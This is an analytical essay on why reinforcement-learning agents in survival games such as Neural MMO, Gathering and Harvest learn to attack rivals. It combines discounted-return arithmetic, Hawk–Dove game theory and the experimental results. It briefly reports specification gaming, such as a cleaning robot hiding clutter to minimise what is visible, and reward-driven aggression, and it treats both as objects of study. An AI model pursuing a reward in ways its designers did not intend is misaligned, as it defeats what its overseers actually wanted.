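# Why eliminating rivals pays in survival games, and whether learned fighting shows aggression

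## Survival games and three explanations of fighting

A survival game is a simulated world in which several agents (programs that observe the game and choose actions) must gather resources to stay alive and can harm one another. Researchers build such games to study how competition shapes what agents learn. In Neural MMO, published by a team at OpenAI, up to 128 agents search a shared map for food and water, and each receives a reward of 1 for every game tick it survives. Hurting a rival earns no reward, yet Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the agents learned to fight. They chose effective styles of attack, moved sideways during combat and struck opportunistically at rivals on the edge of their range.

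Learning to fight was a more modest result than learning to kill, because every agent had to submit one of three attacks on every tick and could not hold fire. In the final experiments, the game also aimed each attack at the rival with the lowest health. The agents therefore learned how to fight and where to stand, and could decline a fight only by keeping their distance. According to OpenAI's *Neural MMO*, the company's own summary of the work, they needed only a few minutes of training to learn to avoid others while foraging, and came to value good ranges and angles of approach later, as they learned how combat worked.

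We still have to explain both what in the game made fighting worthwhile and what in the agent now produces it. The two are easy to confuse because an answer to the first sounds like an answer to the second.

### How a reward for survival produces attacks

Neural MMO's agents learn by reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising things that AI systems have learned, describes this as learning to maximise a numerical reward through repeated trial and error. The game gives each agent a reward at each step. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In Neural MMO the policy is a small neural network that takes in the nearby terrain and the visible condition of nearby agents, and outputs a probability for each possible move and each possible attack. The program draws the action at random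 from those probabilities, so an untrained agent occasionally takes almost every action.

Training aims at more than the next reward. An agent's return is the sum of all the rewards it goes on to collect, with later rewards counted less, and its expected return is the average of that sum over the many ways the game might go. The discount factor, written γ, sets how much less: it is a number below 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more. Where every step alive pays 1, an agent that lives for T more steps has a return of

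1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

Suarez and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. Surviving 50 more steps then gives a discounted return of about 39.5, 100 steps about 63, and 200 steps about 87. The return can't exceed 100, however long the agent lives. The agent gets the same reward for a step whether it kills a rival, eats or stands still, so an attack can raise its expected return only by improving its own chances of survival.

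The training method, policy gradients, produces such improvements without an explicit search for them. For each action an agent took, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards that came afterwards and compares the sum with a baseline, the return that another output of the network predicted from that situation. It then makes the action more probable in similar situations if the sum is above the baseline, and less probable if it is below. Suppose the baseline is 40, and the agent happens to hit a weak neighbour and then lives long enough to collect 55. Hitting weak neighbours becomes slightly more probable. So do other actions from the same stretch of play that did not affect the agent's survival, because the algorithm has no information about which actions caused the good result. Over enough lives, these accidental changes cancel out and the actions that help remain more probable. OpenAI's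 experiments ran for as many as 100 million lives.

The discount factor matters a good deal for fighting because the benefit of an attack often comes late. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on Gathering, a game in which players collect apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of play for a while. Agents with a discount factor nearer to 1 used the beam more readily. Leibo and colleagues thought this was probably because an agent benefits from knocking out a rival only by picking apples undisturbed afterwards.

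All of this can happen without anyone wanting an attack. A reward for staying alive doesn't specify how to do it, and trial and error reinforces whatever works. Dharna and colleagues write that machine learning often gives people "what you asked for but not what you wanted", giving the example of a cleaning robot that minimises visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. Neural MMO only partly fits this pattern. Its reward included nothing for fighting, but the designers wanted to see some, so they encouraged it by making each blow transfer food and water from the victim to the attacker. Gathering is a clearer example, since its players gain nothing directly from a hit.

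### What an attacker stands to gain

Elimination means removing a rival from the game, either permanently, as when an agent dies in Neural MMO, or temporarily, as in Gathering, where a player returns after a fixed number of frames. Even when agents receive no direct reward for eliminations, eliminating a rival can raise the attacker's expected return in three ways.

Eliminating a rival can bring three gains. The first is less competition, because a rival who is out of the game uses up no food. Leibo and colleagues note that competition over the apples is the only possible motive for using the beam in Gathering. The second is safety, because a rival who is gone can no longer strike first. Leibo and colleagues call the first motive "greed", the temptation to take out the other player and collect every apple, and the second "fear", the danger of being the one who drops out. The third gain is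 loot, resources that pass from the victim to the attacker. In Neural MMO, attackers steal food and water. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct* (2025) describes a simulation in which language model agents can attack and kill one another to get energy.

Loot is visible in a recording of the game. The other two gains are things that did not happen, such as a meal the rival never took or a blow it never landed, and an observer can estimate them only by asking how the game would have gone if the rival had survived. A single killing may also bring all three gains. In *Neural MMO v1.3*, an account of later versions of the game, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020) describe a trade-off between the lower risk of foraging quietly and the greater reward of attacking neighbours to "pilfer their resources and cull the competition". That phrase covers both loot and competition, and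 in the same passage they also mention agents that fight only to protect themselves.

All of these gains are means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define terminal goals as ends in themselves and instrumental goals as means to an end. An elimination has instrumental value if it helps bring about something else, such as a longer life, and terminal value if the agent would pursue it for its own sake. They examine reward functions that mix the two and so reward a system for something that is only a means. A designer who rewards agents for kills creates such a mixture. The 2023 Neural MMO competition did something similar. According to *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it scored entrants by the number of tasks their agents completed, and defeating other agents could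 be one of the tasks, so the scoring alone could account for fighting there. The survival reward of 2019 is more instructive because it did not directly reward kills.

### Three explanations of an attack

Suppose a trained agent walks up to a weaker one and kills it. One possible explanation is that the agent predicts, in some form, the results of attacking and of leaving the rival alone, and attacks because it expects attacking to turn out better. Eliminating the rival then has instrumental value for the agent itself.

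The agent may instead have a habit, a response learned from past reward. A weak neighbour at the right distance triggers the attack, much as a red light makes a practised driver brake. The agent attacks without working out the consequences or estimating how useful the attack will be.

Or the agent may have an aggressive disposition, a tendency to harm rivals even when doing so brings no benefit or leaves the agent worse off. Harming rivals would then be something like an end in itself for the agent.

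Habit is the best first guess at why the Neural MMO agents of 2019 fought. Their networks had between 50,000 and 100,000 parameters, with a single linear layer at the core, and kept no memory from one tick to the next, which left little room for working out consequences. The network did predict how long its agent would live, and Suarez and colleagues recorded how that prediction changed as they moved a second agent around the map. But the prediction served as the baseline in training, and separate outputs chose the moves and attacks. Leibo and colleagues trained their Gathering agents with an algorithm from a family that many researchers regard as the leading theory of how animals form habits, and they say their model addresses only the part of cooperative behaviour that arises "by habit".

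Whichever explanation holds, a survival reward does not guarantee an agent that wants to survive. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward reinforces the computations that led to it and need not become something the agent pursues, although textbooks commonly describe the agent's goal as maximising reward. Turner's main precedent is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, training favours agents that head for red objects just as much as agents that head for the goal. Likewise, if striking a weak neighbour went along with a longer life throughout training, an agent that strikes in order to live and one that strikes for the sake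 of striking would have collected the same rewards, so the rewards could not have favoured either.

Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of how the world responds. Suarez and colleagues used a method of this kind. A contributor to an online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that the thesis fails even for these methods because of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that runs its own learning algorithm. That inner algorithm might well come to track reward. The objection is somewhat convincing for large networks with memory, but very weak for a small network that retains nothing between ticks.

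A game rewards attacking if, against a given set of rivals, a policy that attacks has a higher expected return than one that does not. Researchers could check this with arithmetic, or by letting hand-written programs play each other, without training an agent. The three explanations of fighting (calculation, habit and disposition) are instead claims about what goes on in an agent. Each is compatible with a game that rewards attacking, so proving that the incentive exists does not show which explanation is correct.

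The best evidence of an incentive in the 2019 work has this limit too, because it doesn't show how the winners came to attack as they did. Suarez and colleagues put populations that had trained with combat into the same world as populations that had trained only to forage, switched combat on, and found that the fighters easily outperformed the foragers. Skill in combat, which includes skill in avoiding it, evidently helps agents in Neural MMO. That reading needs some care, because the game had ignored the foragers' attacks throughout training, so they entered the tournament with attack choices that no reward had shaped.

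An agent that attacks without an obvious incentive is not necessarily aggressive. In one variant of the game in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023), agents had no clear incentive to compete. They did not seek each other out, yet they almost always attacked an opponent who came within range. This could reflect a disposition to attack, but attacking may also have reduced their reward too little for training to remove it, or the rules may have given it a small benefit that was not obvious. Under another reward rule in the same work, agents learned to hold their fire when an opponent was in range and kills almost vanished, so the learning method does not always produce attackers. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing an agent that has finished training in a game where attacking no longer benefits it. Even then, the agent may keep attacking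 out of habit until new experience overwrites the behavior.

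## When killing a rival raises expected reward

A small model can show when fighting a rival brings a higher expected return than leaving it alone. Its round numbers are illustrative and don't come from an actual game, but it includes everything an attacker can gain: less competition, less danger and loot.

### A model of a single fight

Take an agent that lives beside one rival and earns a reward of r on each step. On each step there is also a chance h that the rival kills it. The agent collects r now, and with probability 1 − h it reaches the next step, where its prospects are the same as before but count for less by the discount factor γ. Its expected return V is therefore

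V = r + γ(1 − h)V, which gives V = r / (1 − γ(1 − h))

Danger and discounting have the same effect in this formula because γ and 1 − h are multiplied together. More generally, discounting by γ gives every policy the same value as no discounting plus a 1 − γ chance of dying on each step (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*). An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore values its future as though it ran a 1% risk of death per step. A rival that adds a real 1% risk per step roughly doubles the effective risk, and so roughly halves the return.

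Now give the agent one chance to attack. It wins with probability p. The loser dies and collects nothing more, while the winner takes loot worth L and lives on without the rival. Write V_shared for the return of an agent that leaves the rival alone and V_alone for the return of one that has killed it. Attacking pays when

p(L + V_alone) > V_shared, or equivalently when p > V_shared / (L + V_alone)

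L represents the loot. With less competition, r is higher in V_alone than in V_shared, because the winner eats what the rival would have eaten. With less danger, h is lower in V_alone, and it is zero if the rival was the only threat.

The reward r stands for food gathered. Neural MMO instead gives a reward of 1 for every tick the agent is alive, whatever it eats, so scarce food would enter through h, as a risk of starving. Suppose sharing the food adds a 1% risk of starvation per step to a 1% risk of attack. An agent receiving 1 per step then has a return of about 34 beside the rival and 100 without it, so even with no loot, attacking raises its expected return once p exceeds about one in three.

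### What the inequality gives in different worlds

In the first example, food is scarce and the rival is dangerous, with γ = 0.99, L = 5 and h = 0.01. The agent gathers 0.5 per step while sharing the food and 1 per step alone. V_shared is then 0.5/0.0199, or about 25, and V_alone is 1/0.01, or 100. Attacking raises expected reward if p exceeds 25/105, or about 0.24. An agent that expects to lose three fights out of four still does slightly better by attacking, because V_shared is only about a quarter of V_alone.

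If food is so plentiful that the agent gathers 0.5 with or without the rival, killing the rival no longer raises its income. V_alone drops to 50, and the threshold rises to about 0.46. If the danger is also removed, loot is the only reason left to attack. The agent then risks a return of 50 to get 55, so it needs to win about 91% of the time. Without loot, winning would return only the 50 it already expects, so attacking would never raise its expected return.

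Replacing dead rivals makes attacking less worthwhile in a similar way. If food is scarce again and the danger returns, but a new rival appears as soon as the old one dies, the winner gains the loot and otherwise returns to its previous life, worth 25. The threshold for attacking rises from 0.24 to about 0.83.

| Situation | V_shared | V_alone | Attack pays if p exceeds | Same, no loot | Same, loot of 5 but the winner pays 20 for injuries |
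| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce food, dangerous rival | 25 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Plentiful food, dangerous rival | 25 | 50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Scarce food, harmless rival | 50 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Plentiful food, harmless rival | 50 | 50 | 0.91 | never | never |
| Scarce food, dangerous rival, replacement at once | 25 | 25 | 0.83 | never | never |

Loot has little effect on whether attacking pays in the top row, but it is decisive in the bottom two. Seeing attackers take loot is therefore weak evidence that loot is why attacking pays. When food is scarce and neighbours are dangerous, removing loot would raise the threshold only from 0.24 to 0.25.

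Without loot, the threshold splits into two factors, (r_shared / r_alone) × (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − h)). The first is the ratio of the incomes and doesn't depend on γ. The second measures danger and depends strongly on γ. At a 1% risk per step, it is 0.92 for a short-sighted agent with γ = 0.9, 0.50 at γ = 0.99 and 0.09 at γ = 0.999. The more an agent values future reward, the more it gains from killing a dangerous neighbour. The income ratio is independent of γ only because fights in the model take no time. In a real game, an agent gives up some foraging during a fight in exchange for more food later, so γ also affects whether killing a competitor for food pays.

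The table's last column includes an injury penalty, c, the reward a winner forgoes while it recovers. The condition becomes p(L + V_alone − c) > V_shared. Even an attacker certain to win should attack only if its gain from killing the rival, L + V_alone − V_shared, is greater than c. With scarce food and a dangerous rival, that gain is about 80, so an injury penalty of 20 only raises the threshold for p from 0.24 to 0.30. With plentiful food and a harmless rival, the gain is 5, so a penalty of 5 is enough to rule out fighting.

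### Injury, death and the value of the future

Biologists have studied this trade-off for half a century, with offspring in place of reward and natural selection in place of training. Their standard model is the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals meet over a piece of food. In the version in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, two Doves share the food. A Dove that meets a Hawk runs away and leaves it the food. Two Hawks fight, and one of them, at random, gets the food while the other is seriously injured. If the food adds B to an animal's expected offspring and the injury subtracts C, a Hawk that meets another Hawk gains (B − C)/2 on average.

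Suppose a fraction x of the population are Hawks, the food is worth B, and the loss from injury is C. A Hawk earns x(B − C)/2 + (1 − x)B on average and a Dove earns (1 − x)B/2. Hawks do better as long as B − xC is positive, so they spread until x = B/C. If B is 10 and C is 50, the population settles at one Hawk in five. If B is greater than C, everyone ends up a Hawk. Leimar and McNamara (2023) give the same rule in *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field.

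In Hawk–Dove, the modeller chooses C, the penalty for losing a fight. In the survival model, nobody has to choose the main penalty, because a dead agent loses exactly V_shared, the future reward it could have expected if it had left the rival alone. The lower V_shared is, the less an agent loses by dying. Suppose a stronger resident keeps a newcomer away from the food, so that the newcomer gathers only 0.05 per step, with the other numbers as in the top row of the table. The newcomer's V_shared is about 2.5, and attacking raises its expected reward if it wins more than about one fight in forty.

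Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, made a similar point about animals that respect ownership. When reproduction depends heavily on winning contests, selection will not favour an individual that respects a convention under which it always loses. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, modelled contests that end when one animal gives up or dies, and included the value of each animal's future. They found that the value of the contested resource relative to the rest of the animal's life was an important influence on the outcome. Leimar and McNamara describe an extreme case in honeybees. At most one newly emerged queen can inherit the colony, so the others have no future to protect, and queens fight to the death even though they are probably relatives. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on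 Developmental Pathway* adds two conditions that favour deadly fights: the resource lies in compact, valuable masses, and competitors cannot leave it. Male *Steinernema* worms meet both conditions because they mature inside a dead insect.

This emphasis on the future revised the field's original account. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tried to explain why animals of the same species seldom kill each other, without assuming that they hold back for the good of the species. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies. A win was worth 60, a retreat without injury 0 and a serious injury −100, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Hawks, which always used dangerous moves, averaged −19.5 against other Hawks. A "Mouse" that fled at the first dangerous move averaged 19.5 against a Hawk, so a population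 of Hawks could not last. They concluded that the stable strategy was "Retaliator", which fights harmlessly until its opponent makes a dangerous move and then responds with one of its own.

Critics soon questioned whether the numbers supported Retaliator, and Leimar and McNamara argue that retaliation was not the crucial factor. An animal's life history determines how much it stands to lose by fighting. Maynard Smith and Price had recognized its importance. When they considered changing the payoff for an uninjured retreat from 0 to −100, as for an animal whose whole reproductive success depends on one battle, all-out fighting became the best strategy. Lowering V_shared in the survival model has the same effect, because it makes walking away worth less.

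### Many competitors

The gain from removing a competitor shrinks quickly as the number of agents grows. If n agents split a fixed supply of food equally and one dies, the survivors divide its share and each one's income rises by a fraction 1/(n − 1). That is 100% with two agents, 11% with ten and 1% with a hundred.

If every agent in each of these worlds gets 0.5 per step, with no danger and γ = 0.99, each has a return of 50. Killing one competitor adds 50 to the killer's return when there are two agents, about 5.6 when there are ten and about 0.5 when there are a hundred. Loot of 5 adds the same amount in every world, so among a hundred agents it makes up about nine-tenths of the killer's gain. Without loot, fighting raises an agent's expected return only if it wins more than 50%, 90% or 99% of its fights with two, ten or a hundred agents, respectively. With loot, these thresholds fall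 to about 48%, 83% and 90%.

The food that a death releases is shared by everyone who is left, but only the attacker risks dying for it. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Nobody can be excluded from it, so each party would rather someone else provided it. Among ten agents, the other eight survivors each gain the same 11% as the killer. They gain it even if the attacker loses, because a fight to the death removes one competitor whoever wins, so it is better to be a bystander than a fighter. Loot, by contrast, goes only to the killer. The safety gained from a kill may be shared or mostly private, since a rival that attacks whoever it meets endangers everyone, while one that is stalking a particular agent mainly endangers that agent.

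Economists found the same effect in contests for money and favours. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied lobbyists who can improve their own case or damage a rival's. Damaging one rival also helps all the others, so Konrad concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, more likely when there are few contestants.

In biology, this effect settled a dispute about spite, which biologists define as behaviour that lowers the lifetime reproductive success of both the victim and the animal that inflicts the harm. Several theorists had predicted that animals in small populations would evolve to harm others indiscriminately out of spite. One suggested example was the "super-territory", which is larger than its holder needs and held to keep others out. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness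 and spite*, showed that the harm would evolve as predicted but would not be spite, because harming some animals eases competition for the rest, including the one that did the harm.

In a well-mixed population of N, selection favours indiscriminate harm when one Nth of that benefit exceeds the fitness an animal loses by inflicting the harm. The fraction is 1/N rather than 1/(n − 1) because Patel and colleagues spread the benefit over the whole population. In their version of the super-territory model, the best territory size is 1/(aN), where a measures how steeply a larger territory reduces the holder's own fertility. Doubling the population therefore halves the best size. The behaviour is selfish, though it looks spiteful if one overlooks the share of the benefit that returns to the animal. True spite, in their analysis, requires an animal to pick out victims less closely related to it than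 the bystanders who benefit.

The same mistake is easy to make with a trained agent. Suppose one of three agents spends effort killing another and takes no loot. This looks like harm for harm's sake because the agent gets less food during the fight, but afterwards it gets half again as much as before the fight for as long as it lives. Whether the killing reduces the agent's total food depends on that later gain as well.

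Evidence from insects fits the small-number prediction only in part. Patel and colleagues point to male fig wasps, which fight over the females inside a fig, and much more fiercely when it holds fewer males. But *Beyond sex allocation*, a review of mating in parasitoid wasps, reports that males of *Melittobia australica*, most of whom die in combat, fought more intensely at higher densities. It cites the explanation that these males have short lives and few chances to mate, so they should fight whenever they meet a competitor. Such poor prospects lower the threshold for fighting, however widely the gain is spread. Higher density also means more encounters, which the 1/(n − 1) rule leaves out.

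The rule also depends on survivors sharing the freed food equally. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (2017) instead assumes that a single Hawk among any number of Doves scares them all away and keeps the entire resource. The gain falls only when there are several Hawks, because they fight one another. A lone Hawk in a group of ten gets ten times the share it would get if all ten were Doves. An agent that can keep others away from a patch of food therefore stands to gain from attacking even in a large population. The gain from killing a rival depends on how many others can reach the food, which may be far fewer than the number of agents on the map.

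### What the model leaves out

The model treats the danger h as fixed, but the danger comes from another agent, whose policy may depend on what the first agent does. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (Kehagias, 2023) analyzes a game that drops this assumption. Two players stand still and may shoot at each other on every turn. Each earns 1 for every turn it stays alive and nothing for a kill, so the only benefit of killing is that the other player can no longer shoot. Among strategies that shoot with the same probability on every turn, the game has exactly two Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Both players always shoot in one equilibrium and never shoot in the other.

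Constant shooting by both players and no shooting by either both last because a player's gain from shooting more often is multiplied by the probability that the other player shoots. The gain is positive if the opponent shoots at all and zero if it never does, which is the model's equivalent of plentiful food, a harmless rival and no loot. With γ = 0.99 and shots that hit one time in ten, Kehagias's formula gives each player a return of about 50 if both keep shooting and 100 if neither does. A game with the same rules can therefore reward attacking some opponents and not others.

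The threat of retaliation can keep the peace. Kehagias considers players who never shoot unless the other one does, and who then shoot on every turn. Two such players are in equilibrium for every discount factor. A player who breaks the peace gets one free shot, but if the shot misses, as it usually will when the player's aim is poor, the other player will shoot back on every turn from then on. The model of a single fight leaves out this later retaliation, because one of the two always dies at once.

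The model also leaves out repeated meetings between agents that know each other. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk--Dove Game* (2019) modifies the Hawk–Dove game in a few biologically realistic ways and finds that a single model can produce open fighting, peaceful sharing and stable dominance relations. An animal that has already lost to a neighbour can defer to it instead of fighting again, and the neighbour then gets most of the benefit of killing it, at no risk.

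With three or more agents, each must also choose whom to attack. A lone attacker's chance of winning is highest against the weakest rival, but the strongest usually takes the most food and poses the most danger. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyses three-way duels in which each player aims at the better shot of its two opponents. The two weaker players therefore both target the best shot, which lowers that player's chance of winning, even though they have no agreement to cooperate. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics, reports the same pattern in three-player experiments, where those leading at the start of the final round suffer the most sabotage. In a survival game, an agent that visibly thrives might draw attacks that calculations considering only two agents at a time would not predict.

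Finally, the agent in the model is given p, but a learning agent has to learn it by fighting. The value it learns is an average over all the situations its network cannot tell apart. In the earlier case of scarce food and a dangerous rival, attacking raises expected return if p exceeds 0.24. Suppose the agent beats half its rivals 40% of the time because they are weak, and the other half only 10% of the time because they are strong. An agent that can tell them apart should attack only the weak ones. If it can't, it wins 25% of its fights overall, which is just above the threshold, so training will push it towards attacking every rival, even though attacking a strong one cuts its expected return by more than half.

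## Removing competition for food

Gathering, an apple-collecting game that Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published in 2017, comes close to isolating one gain from eliminating a rival, which is less competition for food. Players take no loot and cannot die, and being knocked out harms them only because they collect no apples while out of the game. Any fighting the agents learned could therefore be rewarded only through the apples they collected.

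### The Gathering experiment

Two players move around a small grid. Picking up an apple earns a player a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of frames. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other player from the game for a fixed time, but a hit changes neither player's reward.

On each step, a player receives an image of the squares up to 15 ahead of it and 10 to either side. It then picks one of eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam, or standing still. Each player has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the expected return of each action in the current situation. The player takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it acts at random to explore. The share of random actions falls from 100% at the start of training to about 10% at the end.

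After each step, training moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

r + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in the next situation)

where r is the reward the player has just received. Since r is zero for a shot, firing can look attractive only through the second term. The player first has to learn that situations without the rival are good, because it eats more apples in them. The estimate for the shot that removed the rival then rises, followed by the estimates for the earlier hit and for the turn that lined it up. The finished network holds a number for how good it is to fire in a given situation but makes no prediction of what would happen next, which fits the description of a habit.

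Each player had a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The players learned independently, each treating the other as part of its environment without reasoning about how the other was learning. Training lasted 40 million steps, divided into episodes of 1,000 steps. The discount factor was 0.99 except in experiments that varied it.

To measure aggressiveness, Leibo and colleagues counted how often the players fired and divided by the time both were in the game. Otherwise, a pair that kept knocking each other out could look peaceful, because a player left alone has nobody to shoot at. The rate counts shots rather than hits, so a player that fires constantly and misses scores higher than one that fires rarely and hits. It also can't fall to zero during training, because the players sometimes act at random and one random action in eight is a shot.

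### Scarce apples and long removals

Players fired a lot when apples grew back slowly or removed players stayed out for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict cost", but increasing it led to more conflict. A longer removal hurts the player who gets hit and gives the player who fired more time alone with the apples. In the Hawk–Dove game, a heavier penalty for losing makes fighting rarer, because a Dove can escape the penalty by running away. Holding fire in Gathering doesn't offer that protection, because a player who never fires can still get hit.

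An invented example shows how the two settings work together. Suppose the apples grow back at a total rate of 0.5 per frame, so two players get 0.25 each and a player on its own gets all 0.5. If chasing and aiming take 5 frames, during which the attacker collects nothing, it loses 1.25 apples. Removing the rival for 25 frames then gives the attacker an extra 6.25 apples, for a net gain of 5. Removing it for 5 frames gives only 1.25 extra, which just makes up for the loss. Making apples scarcer lowers both the loss and the gain, so in this example it doesn't change which removals are worthwhile. Making them much more plentiful does, because a player can only pick up apples so fast. Once there are more apples than two players can collect, removing a rival doesn't let the attacker eat any more, and it still loses the apples it could have collected while chasing and aiming.

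### Greed and fear in the payoffs

To find out what kind of dilemma the players faced, Leibo and colleagues reduced the whole game to a single choice between two policies. They took policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as "cooperators", and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as "defectors". They then matched sampled pairs for an episode at a time, in every combination, until the average rewards settled. This gave four numbers for each setting of the game:

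- R, what each player gets when both cooperate
- P, what each gets when both defect
- T, what a defector gets against a cooperator
- S, what a cooperator gets against a defector

The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and there is a temptation to defect. The temptation can come from greed, defined as T > R, or fear, defined as P > S. The prisoner's dilemma has both. In a standard example, R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, so a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

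Some settings of Gathering produced no dilemma. Most of those that did were prisoner's dilemmas, because knocking out the rival gives a player time alone with the apples whether or not the rival also shoots. A player who shoots a peaceful rival can take all the apples, so T > R. Two shooters tend to take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone. A peaceful player facing a shooter gets none, which is why P > S. Calling P > S "fear" is therefore slightly misleading, since even the player who shoots back gains mainly by eating undisturbed.

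The cooperators were probably easy to hit, because they had trained in worlds where players seldom fired and had little practice at avoiding the beam. Equally peaceful policies that dodged better might have reduced the gain from shooting, and the estimates of T and S would then have been closer to R.

### How the agents' own settings changed the fighting

Leibo and colleagues found that, under the same rules, agents with a higher discount factor used the beam more. In the example above, removing a rival for 25 frames is worth about 4 apples after discounting at γ = 0.99 but only about a third of an apple at γ = 0.9, so at the lower value a couple of missed shots would cancel the gain. When apples were very plentiful, even the agents with the higher discount factor did not learn to shoot, because the apples grew back faster than one player could collect them.

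Each agent learned from a store of its recent steps. Enlarging that store from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps had the opposite effect, reducing use of the beam. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the extra examples of the rival's behaviour, which help an agent avoid being hit more than they help it aim.

Agents with larger neural networks fired more. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary for general readers, reports that this held however scarce the apples were. Larger networks fired more because shooting is harder to learn than gathering. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit a moving rival twice it has to track it and turn to face it. A small network may never learn to do this well enough for shooting to be worthwhile.

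This is a plausible reading of the results, although the experiment did not test it directly, for example by giving small networks help with aiming. If it is right, the networks shot at different rates because they differed in skill. Both sizes of network faced the same rules and reward, but the larger one was better at obtaining a gain available to both. The rate of fire would then not show whether a network had a peaceful or aggressive disposition.

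A second game, Wolfpack, supports this reading because network size has the opposite effect there. Two "wolves" chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set capture distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. This represents the risk that a lone wolf loses the carcass to scavengers. Agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the capture distance was longer. Some learned to find each other before hunting, and others to find the prey and wait for their partner.

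In Wolfpack, agents with larger networks cooperated more. Hunting alone is the simpler policy because a wolf can ignore its partner, while hunting together requires coordination. Agents that stored more experience also cooperated more, because they had more opportunity to learn to coordinate. A higher discount factor made agents less cooperative in both games.

Leibo and colleagues use the comparison to argue against modelling such conflicts as a single choice between cooperating and defecting. Both games contain prisoner's dilemmas, so their payoff matrices can look the same, but a larger network shifts behaviour in opposite directions in the two games. The matrices leave out how hard each policy is to learn.

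In its summary, DeepMind suggests thinking of the agents as approximations to the perfectly rational actor of economics, whereas the research paper emphasizes habit. The two descriptions are compatible as long as the game stays the same, because with enough training a habit can lead to the same action that a calculation would recommend.

### Keeping others away from a shared resource

With only two players, the one who fires gets the whole benefit of the other's absence. With more, much of the benefit should go to bystanders, because the food is divided among many competitors. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained twelve agents together in a game now known as Harvest. An apple still gives a reward of 1, and a single hit with the beam removes a player for 25 steps but again earns no reward.

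The difference is how apples grow back. On each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples are nearby, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and 0% if there are none. If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. A single agent playing alone learned to leave enough apples for regrowth, but a group has the usual problem of shared resources, because an apple that one agent leaves may go to another.

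For about the first 900 episodes, the twelve agents got better at finding apples, found no use for the beam and largely stopped firing it. Then they became so good at harvesting that they emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From around episode 1,500, agents learned that when apples were very scarce, they could hit a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. Later they also did this when apples were more plentiful.

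The total harvest rose as the fighting spread and ended slightly above its early peak. With some players out of the game, fewer were eating at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

The beam had little value while the agents were poor harvesters, but it became valuable once they harvested well enough to make apples scarce. The rules stayed the same throughout, so whether a game rewards attacking can depend on how far the other players have progressed in training.

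Perolat and colleagues measured the incentive to shoot by comparing the returns of players whose policy used the beam with those of players whose policy did not, for every mix of the two. After 3,000 episodes, the players who fired got higher returns whatever the others did. Everyone firing was therefore the only stable outcome, although the group as a whole did best with seven players who never fired. This incentive can explain why shooting spread to times when food was more plentiful, without assuming that it had become a habit detached from its original purpose. But the comparison averages over whole episodes, so it doesn't show whether each shot fired when food was plentiful was worthwhile.

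The results were different earlier in training, after 500 episodes. Each extra player who used the beam raised everyone else's returns, including those of players who never fired, which fits the idea that elimination is a public good.

An agent can keep more of the benefit of removing rivals by defending a territory. Perolat and colleagues ran a version of the game in which only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others out and harvest there without exhausting the apples. The other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map, and the agent with the beam collected more than they did. When every agent had the beam and walls divided the map, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance gained the same advantage. Rewards were more unequal when each region had a single entrance, and the inequality disappeared when there were several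 entrances or no walls. On a map with one richer region, the other agents never caught up with the first to learn.

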